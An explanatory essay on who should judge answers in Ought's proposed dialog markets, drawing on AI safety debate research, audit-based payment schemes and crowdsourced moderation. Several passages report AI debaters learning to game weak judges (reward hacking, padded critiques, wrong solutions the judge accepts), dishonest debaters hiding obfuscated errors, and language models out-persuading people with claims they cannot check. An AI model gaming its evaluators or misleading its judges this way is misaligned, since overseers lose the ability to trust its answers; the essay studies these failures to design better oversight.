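# Who judges the answers in a dialog market: designers, trusted participants, askers and bettors

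## What a dialog market is and why its answers need a judge

A dialog market is a system that rewards people and computer programs for helping to answer a question in conversation. One person, the asker, posts the question and pledges money towards answering it. Participants work on the question and go back to the asker for details, and the system divides the money among them according to how much each one helped. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a researcher in machine learning and cognitive science, proposed the idea in a 2016 technical report called *Dialog Markets*. He developed it further at Ought, a non-profit he cofounded.

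The report begins by noting that in 2016 Google could name the capital of Turkey but was little help to someone choosing a career. Good career advice depends on facts about the person, which someone has to ask for. A doctor whose patient complains of stomach pain asks when it started and where it hurts before suggesting a cause. Stuhlmüller wanted a mechanism that would pay for this kind of exchange.

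Vague questions like these usually have no agreed correct answers to check contributions against. Somebody therefore has to judge which contributions get paid, and if they judge badly, the market will pay for bad answers.

### How a pledge becomes a payment

In a talk about Ought's work, Stuhlmüller gave the example of a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. Suppose she pledges $100 towards the question "Should I have this operation?"

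Under the plan on Ought's web page *Dialog Markets*, she would open an app on her phone and chat with what looks like one well-informed partner. The chat runs on a workspace, a set of notes in ordinary language that many contributors can edit. *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (Stuhlmüller, 2017) pictured it as a branching outline that starts empty. At each small step, a contributor adds, rewords, moves or deletes a note, or waits for somebody else to act. A note addressed to the asker reaches her as a message, and her reply appears as a new branch beneath it. She never sees most of the other changes.

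For the eye operation, a contributor with medical training might ask how strong her prescription is and attach a note about suitability to her reply. Someone else might start a branch on cost and add a sub-question, which a small program answers by adding up ten years of spending on glasses. A third person might notice that she drives at night and that nobody has asked about her job.

The workspace was there mainly to support machine learning. The dialog systems of the time learned from transcripts by predicting each line from the lines before it. Stuhlmüller thought this hopeless for conversations that require serious reasoning, because transcripts don't record the reasoning behind each line. Notes in a workspace record it, so every edit by a person becomes a training example for a program that might later make the same edit. The notes also let a person step in exactly where a program fails.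 He suspected that a group of people editing a workspace could produce helpful dialogs without any machine learning. If so, the system could begin with human contributors and hand over more of the work as programs improved.

Ought expected the money to attract both experts and programmers. Experts would browse open dialogs on a website, perhaps after signing a confidentiality agreement, and earn rewards for useful edits. Programmers would earn rewards through their bots. Rewards would also give bots a principled basis for skipping edits, since a bot that can estimate an edit's reward in advance can leave the edit out if the estimate is negative.

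Someone still has to divide the $100. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* describes a similar case in which someone offers $100 to whoever improves a Wikipedia article and finds about 500 edits at the end of the month. Some edits changed a single character, some rewrote whole passages, and some undid other edits. The average edit is worth 20 cents, but paying a reviewer $15 an hour to spend five minutes on each would cost $625, more than six times the pledge. Ought's solution was to judge a few randomly chosen contributions in depth and estimate the value of the rest from easy-to-check signals, such as who wrote them.

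Judging is hard even with plenty of time. An asker who can say that the whole conversation was worth $100 to her may have no idea what the ninth note was worth. Ought suggested asking her which contributions helped most, whether one helped more than another, and how much worse off she would have been without a given one. A statistical model would then infer a price from all her replies. Some contributions also can't be judged until later ones arrive. A deletion can be vandalism or the first step of a large improvement, and a judge can't tell which until the next edit. A fair price must also leave both sides better off, so it has to fall between what the work was worth to the asker and what the effort cost the contributor.

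### The circle in the proposal

Ought suggested letting the market price its own contributions. For a note on night driving, for example, the system would open a second dialog with the question "How much should we pay for this contribution?" People and programs would earn rewards for working on that question too.

Stuhlmüller saw the difficulty with this from the start, and called it the grounding problem in the abstract of the 2016 report. Contributors have good incentives only if the answers to the pricing question are good, and those answers are good only if the people who give them have good incentives. A second dialog needs a third to price its contributions, and so on. The chain has to end in a verdict, a judgment that the system treats as settling what an answer is worth. Recursion may well make that verdict easier to reach by breaking a large question into smaller ones, but the system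 still needs one.

Answers are hardest to judge when contributors disagree. In his talk, Stuhlmüller gave two possible answers to the surgery question: no, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits, and yes, because over ten years the operation saves her money and time. He pointed out that someone without medical knowledge cannot tell which is better. Contributors who back different answers will start to collect evidence for their own side and attack the other side's evidence. The dialog then becomes a debate, in which two or more parties argue for competing answers before a judge, who picks the best-supported one.

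Under the simplest rule, the winning side receives the whole $100. Suppose "no" is the right answer for this asker, and the judge picks the right answer with probability q. The "no" side then earns 100q dollars on average, and the "yes" side earns 100(1 − q). If the judge is right nine times in ten, the sides earn $90 and $10, so a contributor free to choose a side has a strong incentive to choose the true one. If the judge is right six times in ten, they earn $60 and $40, so the misleading case is more profitable if it costs over $20 less to prepare. At five in ten, both sides earn the same on average, and below that the true side earns less.

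A market can split the payment between the winner and other contributors. Ought wanted to pay for helpfulness. By that standard, a contributor who argued for the operation and pointed out a real drawback of wearing glasses might deserve a share, even if the asker rightly decides against surgery. But then the judge has to decide which of the losing side's arguments helped and which misled, and that takes more knowledge than picking a winner.

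### The same problem in AI safety

AI safety researchers call a version of this difficulty scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their judges. Developers train many such systems by scoring their answers, and if the person scoring them cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible one, training will favour plausible ones. In his talk, Stuhlmüller argued that waiting for results does not solve this, because the results of advice can take ten years to arrive and still need interpreting. Nor can the judge rely on checking the reasoning, since people delegate a question precisely because somebody else knows more about it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that people have limited knowledge and reasoning ability and a range of biases, so two ways of putting the same question to them can produce judgments of different quality.

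All of this applies to people as well as machines. Stuhlmüller gave the example of a funder who pays a university to find the best treatment for cancer. The researchers care about the treatment, but also about looking impressive and collecting citations. He proposed treating human experts and machine learning systems alike, as if they wanted only a high score. He doubted that this assumption would be enough in the end, but thought it a good place to start, because a mechanism that works under it does not depend on the experts' goodwill.

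### What Ought did next

Ought went on to study the judging problem and seems never to have built the market. It described its focus as how to train programs to answer questions when feedback on answer quality is hard or impossible to get. Much of its research concerned factored cognition, the idea that a group can solve a hard problem in small pieces even though each member sees little of the whole.

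*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, published in 2018 by Owain Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, explored whether a program could use quick judgments, made after 30 seconds or ten minutes, to help predict slow and careful ones. A dialog market would need the same kind of prediction to price contributions that nobody has time to examine. The researchers collected 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who estimated quantities and rated the truth of political statements. They reported serious limitations in this dataset and concluded that a good test would need further work.

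Ought also ran experiments in which an honest expert and a misleading one answered questions before a judge who had not read the source material. These experiments resembled debates but lacked the economic incentives of a market. When the moderator of Stuhlmüller's talk asked whether the honest expert was rewarded, Stuhlmüller said that this was the long-run plan, and that for the time being Ought relied on participants to do the right thing.

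By 2022 Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun were arguing that developers should supervise the steps of a system's reasoning rather than its final results. Stuhlmüller now runs Elicit, a company that helps researchers and analysts synthesize evidence, with a focus on the life sciences. His homepage lists papers and reports from 2018 to 2023, and none of their summaries describes a working dialog market. Evidence about how such a market would behave has to come from related cases: debate experiments, websites where people pay for answers, reputation systems and betting markets.

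### Four judges and three tests

For the woman with the glasses, there are four places to look for a verdict.

The first is the designer of the system, meaning the people who run it or evaluators they appoint and instruct. The designer could hire an ophthalmologist to read the whole workspace and decide which notes deserve money.

Participants who are trusted on a topic could also judge the answers. If an optometrist has judged answers to earlier eye questions well, her opinion of a new note might count for more than a stranger's, and so might the opinion of a colleague she trusts.

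The asker herself could decide, as the person who pledged the money and has to live with the answer.

Or the system could rely on bettors, who stake money on how a later verdict will come out or on the answer itself. Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, describes a design for public discussions in which speakers are rewarded in proportion to the information that betting prices gain during their turn. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version in which language models buy and sell claims, and the resulting price replaces a judge's ruling.

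Ought's post on microtasks contains elements of all four: in-depth evaluation, extra weight for particular users' upvotes, questions to the payer, and rewards for contributors who correctly predict what a contribution will earn. One design from Manifold Markets, a betting site, also mixes the sources in practice. Traders submit possible answers and bet on them, the asker picks the winner, and those who hold shares in it split the pool. The traders are betting on the asker's opinion, so their prices can't be a better guide to the truth than her judgment.

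Three tests apply to each of these judges, and the simplest is whether the judge knows the answer. The asker knows how much her glasses annoy her and how she feels about risk, but not the complication rate. Waiting until after the operation only partly helps, because a good result does not show that the risk was worth taking, and she will never find out how the next ten years would have gone with glasses.

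A judge who knows the answer also needs a reason to report it honestly. An eye surgeon may understand the operation better than anyone else in the market, but may also favor it because they earn a living by performing it. The asker gains by calling good advice useless if the system returns unspent money to her. An evaluator on a flat fee has no stake in either answer, so they have little to lose by skimming the workspace.

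The last test is whether contributors can manipulate the judge. Ought expected them to try. If long comments tend to earn high ratings and a system starts to reward length, people will write long, empty comments, and length will stop being a sign of quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Contributors can also try to manipulate the verdict directly. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction markets paragraphs to ponder* (2026) quotes a report on an "oracle", a system that settles bets by combining cryptocurrency, voting and game theory. A bet there on the word "Donk" in a video from Bucharest led to a nine-day dispute, although judging it took no expertise, only listening to a recording. Nobody had heard the word when the video was first broadcast, and dozens of bettors now accuse an entrepreneur of gaming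 the system.

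## What a debate shows the person who judges it

Whoever decides the eye-surgery question, whether a hired surgeon or the woman herself, will first read what the two sides have written. AI safety researchers have studied how much such reading helps a judge decide. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by making them argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped this would produce honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's ability.

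In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, as when the winner takes the whole $100. The judge can simply be told to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing".

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a liar gives the opponent something to expose, and both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

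### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has one fact left to check, which she can look up, even though she hasn't compared beaches, prices or weather. The debate also has to continue after she feels sure, because she may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned the passport.

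A debate about prime numbers shows the narrowing. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but this judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many of her seven lie in each half of the range. She says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the upper half contains only two, so he challenges that count. Alice splits her three into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges 9 to 12. She then claims one prime in the pair 9 and 10 and one in the pair 11 and 12. Bob challenges 9 and 10, and Alice has to say which is prime. She picks 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3 and rules for Bob.

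If Alice's total is false, at least one part must be false too however she divides it, so Bob can trace the error to smaller and smaller ranges. Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes only about twenty challenges. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman described the same hope for debate in general, that every answer people rely on should trace back to something a human fully understood.

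Irving and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a simple program, H. H must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single agent supplies a solution and H only checks it, H can answer questions in the larger class NP, whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find, as with a completed sudoku.

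A debate adds an opponent, Bob. Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, with H ruling for her at the end. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) holds, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

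The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final check. It also assumes that anything the debaters reveal from outside the debate is genuine, because nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays covered. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

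"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Evidence the judge cannot see

A debater in the pixel game can choose a misleading pixel but can't forge one. In early language experiments with a similar design, debaters read a long passage that the judge couldn't see and argued over a question about it. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions.

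*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of debate. In the first studies, in 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the source. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that, under the same condition, debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

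Some of the early gains therefore probably came from the judge seeing more evidence, rather than checking arguments better. Both matter in a dialog market. If a surgeon quotes a complication rate from a journal, he gives the asker a fact that she lacked, and she can rely on it if the system verifies quotations. But if he argues that the published rate doesn't apply to someone who drives at night, she has to follow his reasoning, and experiments with hidden passages are weak evidence that she can.

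In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judges. One language model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers could score the verdicts because a computer can check the solutions. They compared this debate with a version in which the proposer argued alone.

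Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, raising the judges' score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. The critics there were no better than the judges at spotting errors, and the judges tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. These are plausible reasons for the lack of improvement, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

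A single critique also provided nearly all of the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is in some tension with the theory, in which extra rounds let a judge settle harder questions. These models may have been unable to use the extra rounds well because they had no training in debate. The result suggests that a market should pay for one good objection before paying for a long exchange.

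### People as judges

Debate seems to help human judges even when no passage is hidden from them. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

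Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, so they were still wrong more than two times in five after reading both sides. After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The improvement after debate is encouraging, but random guessing would score 50%, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower.

Counting only confident judges and combining several people's votes both made the verdicts more reliable. Judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, against 61% for all judges in that sample. When several people's votes were combined, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

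Language models were less dependable judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of three copies of the same model, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up after discussion more often than a copy that alone had the wrong one. In panels of different models, the lone wrong answer was given up more often. A market that uses models as judges would therefore need to test each one, and its designers should be wary of treating several copies of a model as independent opinions.

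### Winning without being right

The participants in these studies had no stake in the debate, and nobody had trained the debaters to win. A market would pay people to win, so they would look for whatever persuades the judge.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway the people who judge debates. In the study, 369 people judged debates about four detective stories they had not read, and earned 50 cents extra for naming the real culprit. In most debates, one side padded its argument, used jargon, reasoned fallaciously, or kept returning to the information it presented first. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only examples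 that swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary bad rhetoric might have less effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because each story kept the same order throughout. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been easier. A more useful result for market designers is that judges who explained their choice by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the other judges who gave explanations. Asking judges to name the evidence behind a verdict might help, although careful judges may just be more likely to mention evidence.

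Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when debaters learn from their rewards. One language model solved mathematics problems as Alice and criticized the solutions as Bob. A weaker model voted eight times on each case, and the two roles split the reward in proportion to their votes. If six votes favored Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. This is close to a dialog market that splits a pledge between two contributors.

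Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, and it stayed near its peak for much longer with Bob. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

But this worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every case, because the judge favored long critiques. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this, though a smaller problem remained, since a critic sometimes needs more space to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

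### Persuasion with no opponent

People can also be swayed by how much an arguer says. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much an arguer can change someone's opinion when nobody argues back. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a language model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

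The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The language models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the human persuaders did. In a later experiment with real money, a model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

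The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

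This does not show that people would pick the wrong side in a debate. The policy proposals had no correct answers to check against, so a change of opinion could not count as a mistake. There was also no opponent to point out false claims, and having one is the main reason to hold a debate. If two equally fluent models argued opposite sides, their persuasive effects might largely cancel out.

The result shows that a reader without help can't be expected to filter out false claims, and that a debate between unequal sides may be unfair. In a dialog market, a surgeon with ten spare minutes could face a bot that writes five times as much per reply, so a shared word limit would be a sensible precaution. Relying on persuasion to wear off would be less reassuring. In the policy experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a market would have paid out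 long before then.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater may still win even if the judge ignores style, checks every quotation and never gets a simple question wrong. In the debate about primes, Bob caught Alice because he could count the primes in each half himself. With a harder problem, he might know that her conclusion is false but not where the mistake is.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, in debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had already found ways to deal with several other tricks. For example, they made debaters state explicit claims to stop them from steering the discussion away from weak points.

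Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a huge number known to have factors that no known method can find efficiently. Alice claims that it has none. She splits her claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. Bob knows that at least one part is false but can't say which. If he guesses, Alice splits that part again, and this continues until the judge checks a small range that almost certainly contains no factor. An honest argument would look similar, because every step the judge checked would be right. Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard, but they found their physics examples much harder to tell from honest arguments.

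Random checks don't help much with a long argument. If an argument has a thousand steps and its conclusion depends on one that is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The honest side may also have good reasons that it can't write down. An experienced surgeon may recognize a bad forecast from having seen many patients, but not be able to say which of its hundred assumptions is wrong.

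*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives one theoretical answer, in which the honest side has a higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a person could check, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down, and the process repeats until a human judges the last claim. Alice gains from an error in Bob's estimates only if she gets its direction right, and she gains in proportion to its size.

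Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she repeats the trick at the next level, he is off by about a hundredth, so she earns very little from an error she can't find herself.

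Bob can also give low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument, so an honest prover like Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. A chain of ten steps that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because ten separate risks of 1% can add up to 10%. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has a ρ of only 4.

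The guaranteed reward for honesty is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, it is 1/256 for the claim about studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-step chain. A long chain of reasoning can therefore be correct and still leave its author with almost no guaranteed reward.

Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and Bob needs somewhat more computing power than she has. If every argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects that answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they care more about not endorsing falsehoods. A market with the same rule would sometimes not pay for good advice. A July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The proof also treats the human's answer to the final claim as correct.

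### What the judge still has to supply

If the winner takes the whole $100, the accuracy figures from Carro and colleagues imply that debate would raise the true side's average earnings from $41.30 to $57.60. Debate would thus reward helping the asker rather than misleading her. But the true side would lead by only $15.20, so a misleading case could still be more profitable if it were cheap enough to prepare. Weighted voting would widen the lead to about $31. These figures come from unfamiliar topics and judges selected for their mixed beliefs, so a real market could do better or worse.

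Any of the four judges could read the same debate. It might save a hired surgeon from reading the whole workspace, show a trusted optometrist an objection she had missed, or give the asker a complication rate she didn't know. Bettors could use it to predict the verdict. In each case the debate gives the judge better information, but somebody still has to check the final claim and decide how much it matters. A debate can't settle how much risk the asker should accept to avoid wearing glasses, and it doesn't give a judge a reason to be careful or impartial.

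## The designer's judgment, applied to a small sample

A designer can hire a careful and impartial judge, but an ophthalmologist who spends an hour deciding what a note about night driving is worth will charge more than the note could earn. Ought therefore planned to buy such judgments rarely. A slow, costly and careful judgment is called a deep evaluation, and the probability that a contribution receives one is the audit rate, written ε (unrelated to the ε in the previous section).

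### Paying for a random few

In the simplest scheme, the designer holds a lottery. With probability ε, an evaluator studies a contribution in depth and decides what reward r it deserves, and the system pays r/ε. Otherwise the contributor gets nothing.

Suppose a note is worth $2 and the audit rate is 5%. The contributor receives $40 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise, which averages $2. The average equals the note's value, r, at any audit rate, ε, because ε × r/ε = r. A contributor who cares only about average earnings therefore has as much reason to do good work as if somebody judged every note. The designer saves most of the cost of judging. Reviewing all 500 edits in Ought's Wikipedia example would cost $625, while reviewing one in twenty would cost about $31.

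But any single payment now depends heavily on luck. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The average squared payment is ε(r/ε)², or r²/ε, and subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of r²(1/ε − 1). For the $2 note, this is 4 × 19 = 76. The standard deviation, its square root, is about $8.72, more than four times the average payment. Someone who writes twenty such notes, worth $40 in total, has a 36% chance of earning nothing.

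The asker bears some of this risk too. Suppose that ten of the 500 edits are worth $10 each and the rest are worthless. There is a 60% chance that the evaluator looks at none of the ten, and then nobody gets paid. If the evaluator picks one, its author is owed $200 from a pledge of $100. A single asker could not even this out, but a platform could by pooling many pledges.

Ought knew that real contributors dislike this much risk, and presented the lottery only as a baseline. It shows that contributors can have the right incentives even with little supervision. The remaining task is to make payments less variable without biasing them much. Ought's post traces this view to a conversation with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI safety debate.

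### Predicting the other rewards

Ought's next scheme pays everybody. Contributors whose work the evaluator judges receive exactly r. For everyone else, a program estimates the reward that a deep evaluation would have set, which is called reward prediction. The program learns from the judged examples and uses cheap signals x, such as the author's past rewards, other people's votes, and perhaps the text itself. It produces a range of possible rewards with a probability for each, and the system pays the average, f(x). A contributor can therefore expect

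εr + (1 − ε)f(x).

Suppose a contributor spends an hour checking a complication rate in a note against the original trial. The check makes the note $1 more valuable, but the note looks the same and attracts the same votes. At an audit rate of 5%, the extra work earns 5 cents. If the contributor instead asks friends for upvotes, and these add $1 to the prediction without improving the note, the upvotes earn 95 cents.

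If the predictor registers half of the real improvement, the author would earn about 53 cents for it. So the incentive depends on whether f responds to the quality of this particular note. A predictor that relies on authors' track records may be right most of the time and still give an established author little reason to work hard on the next note. The only reason would be the risk that an audit finds the note careless and lowers the predictions for later ones.

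This is why Goodhart's law is such a serious threat here. Ought illustrated it with long comments. Suppose padding a note takes 10 cents' worth of effort and raises the prediction by 50 cents. The padding then brings in 47.5 cents on average, and anyone who notices will start doing it. The evaluator will eventually mark down padded notes, and the program will stop rewarding length after enough of these verdicts. But 500 edits a month at a 5% audit rate produce only 25 verdicts, and by the time the program has enough, contributors may have found another signal to exploit.

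Ought summarized this as "markets are anti-inductive". It expected machine learning methods for shifting data to keep the problem within acceptable limits, but had no test to support this. It also suggested paying people whose signals predict the verdict well. Someone whose upvotes usually match the evaluator's opinion would then lose income by trading votes with friends. Where the predicted range is wide, the system could collect more information before paying anyone.

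### Using audits to correct the predictions

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for problems of this kind. It could be applied to Ought's scheme, although Ought did not propose it. The system would pay everybody f(x). When the evaluator judges a contribution, the system would also pay (r − f(x))/ε, which is negative if the prediction was too high. The average payment is again f(x) + ε(r − f(x))/ε = r.

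Contributors no longer gain by inflating the prediction, because each extra dollar of f(x) costs them $20 in the one case in twenty where an audit happens, and quality that the prediction misses earns its full value. The variance of the payment is now (r − f(x))²(1/ε − 1), so payment depends on luck only to the extent that the prediction is wrong. If the program predicts $1.50 for the $2 note, the standard deviation falls from $8.72 to about $2.18.

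| Rule, for a $2 note predicted at $1.50 | Average payment | Standard deviation | Earned by $1 of invisible quality | Earned by $1 of empty signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $2.00 | $8.72 | $1.00 | nothing |
| Verdict if judged, prediction if not | about $1.53 | $0.11 | $0.05 | $0.95 |
| Prediction for all, corrected by audits | $2.00 | $2.18 | $1.00 | nothing |

However, contributors can end up owing money. If the program predicts $1.50 for a worthless answer and an audit exposes it, the author keeps the $1.50 but owes $30, a net debt of $28.50. The system can collect this only if the author has left a deposit. With no deposit, such answers earn $1.43 each on average, and with a $10 deposit they still earn about 93 cents. The profit disappears only when the deposit reaches $28.50. At an audit rate of 1%, the deposit would have to be $148.50, so a designer who wants to spend less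 on judging must require larger deposits.

Honest people can owe money too. Someone whose note is worth $1, but for which the program predicted $1.50, owes $8.50 after an audit even though the note helped. The designer can reduce the necessary deposit by replacing f(x) with a lower starting payment. With a starting payment of 50 cents, the deposit falls to $9.50, but the standard deviation for the $2 note rises to about $6.54. With a starting payment of zero, nobody needs a deposit, and the rule is the same as the lottery.

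### A model of one trusted moderator

Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, applied similar ideas to online discussions. Ideally, a trusted moderator would read every comment and decide whether it deserved attention. Under his plan, which he called virtual moderation, the moderator judges only a limited number of comments, and a machine learning model predicts how the moderator would have judged the rest. Readers vote as usual, but the model uses their votes only as evidence of what the moderator would decide. It can give weight to downvotes from a reader who usually agrees with the moderator and ignore downvotes from one who usually doesn't.

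There is some evidence that readers' votes carry the necessary information. In *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004), Lampe and Resnick studied the technology site Slashdot, where thousands of users rated comments. They concluded with a "qualified yes" that such a system can separate good comments from bad quickly and consistently. They qualified it partly because much of a conversation could go by before users had identified its best and worst comments. In a dialog market, a slow rating could still set a fair payment, but it would come too late to warn an asker about bad advice.

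In an online discussion of Christiano's proposal, a reader described a simple attack. The attacker creates several sockpuppets, fake accounts that one person controls, and finds or writes comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The accounts vote on these comments in a fixed pattern: the first always votes up, the second always votes down, and so on. The model learns that the pattern goes with hidden comments. The attacker then applies the pattern to a good comment by somebody else, and the model hides it.

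Christiano replied with a result from learning theory. Over a long series of predictions, a suitable algorithm does nearly as well as the best rule available to it. One available rule is to ignore the attacker's accounts, so fake votes can't do much harm on average. But he accepted that an attacker who also writes comments can make the prediction problem itself harder.

Good average performance doesn't help the person whose good comment is hidden. Suppose the attacker posts 990 pieces of spam, uses the pattern on all of them, and then uses it on ten good comments. A model that relies on the pattern is right 99% of the time and hides all ten. Another contribution to the discussion described a stronger attack. If software writes so much dull spam that honest readers stop voting on it, the fake accounts supply the only votes that the model can learn from. Christiano answered that a forum was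 already in trouble if someone could post unlimited spam, but he agreed that his system might encourage more of it and that this could be fatal in the short term. He suggested admitting newcomers through existing friendships, a modest fee or a verified identity. Charging each commenter for the cost of evaluating the comment would also help, but he thought it was a much bigger change.

In *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, Wei Dai (2016) took up a related idea from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, in which people bet on what the moderators would decide. Each commenter must also stake money on the moderators approving the comment, which works like a refundable deposit. Christiano agreed that the deposit was the part that fixed the security problem. Another commenter objected that a forum requiring deposits would get very few contributions.

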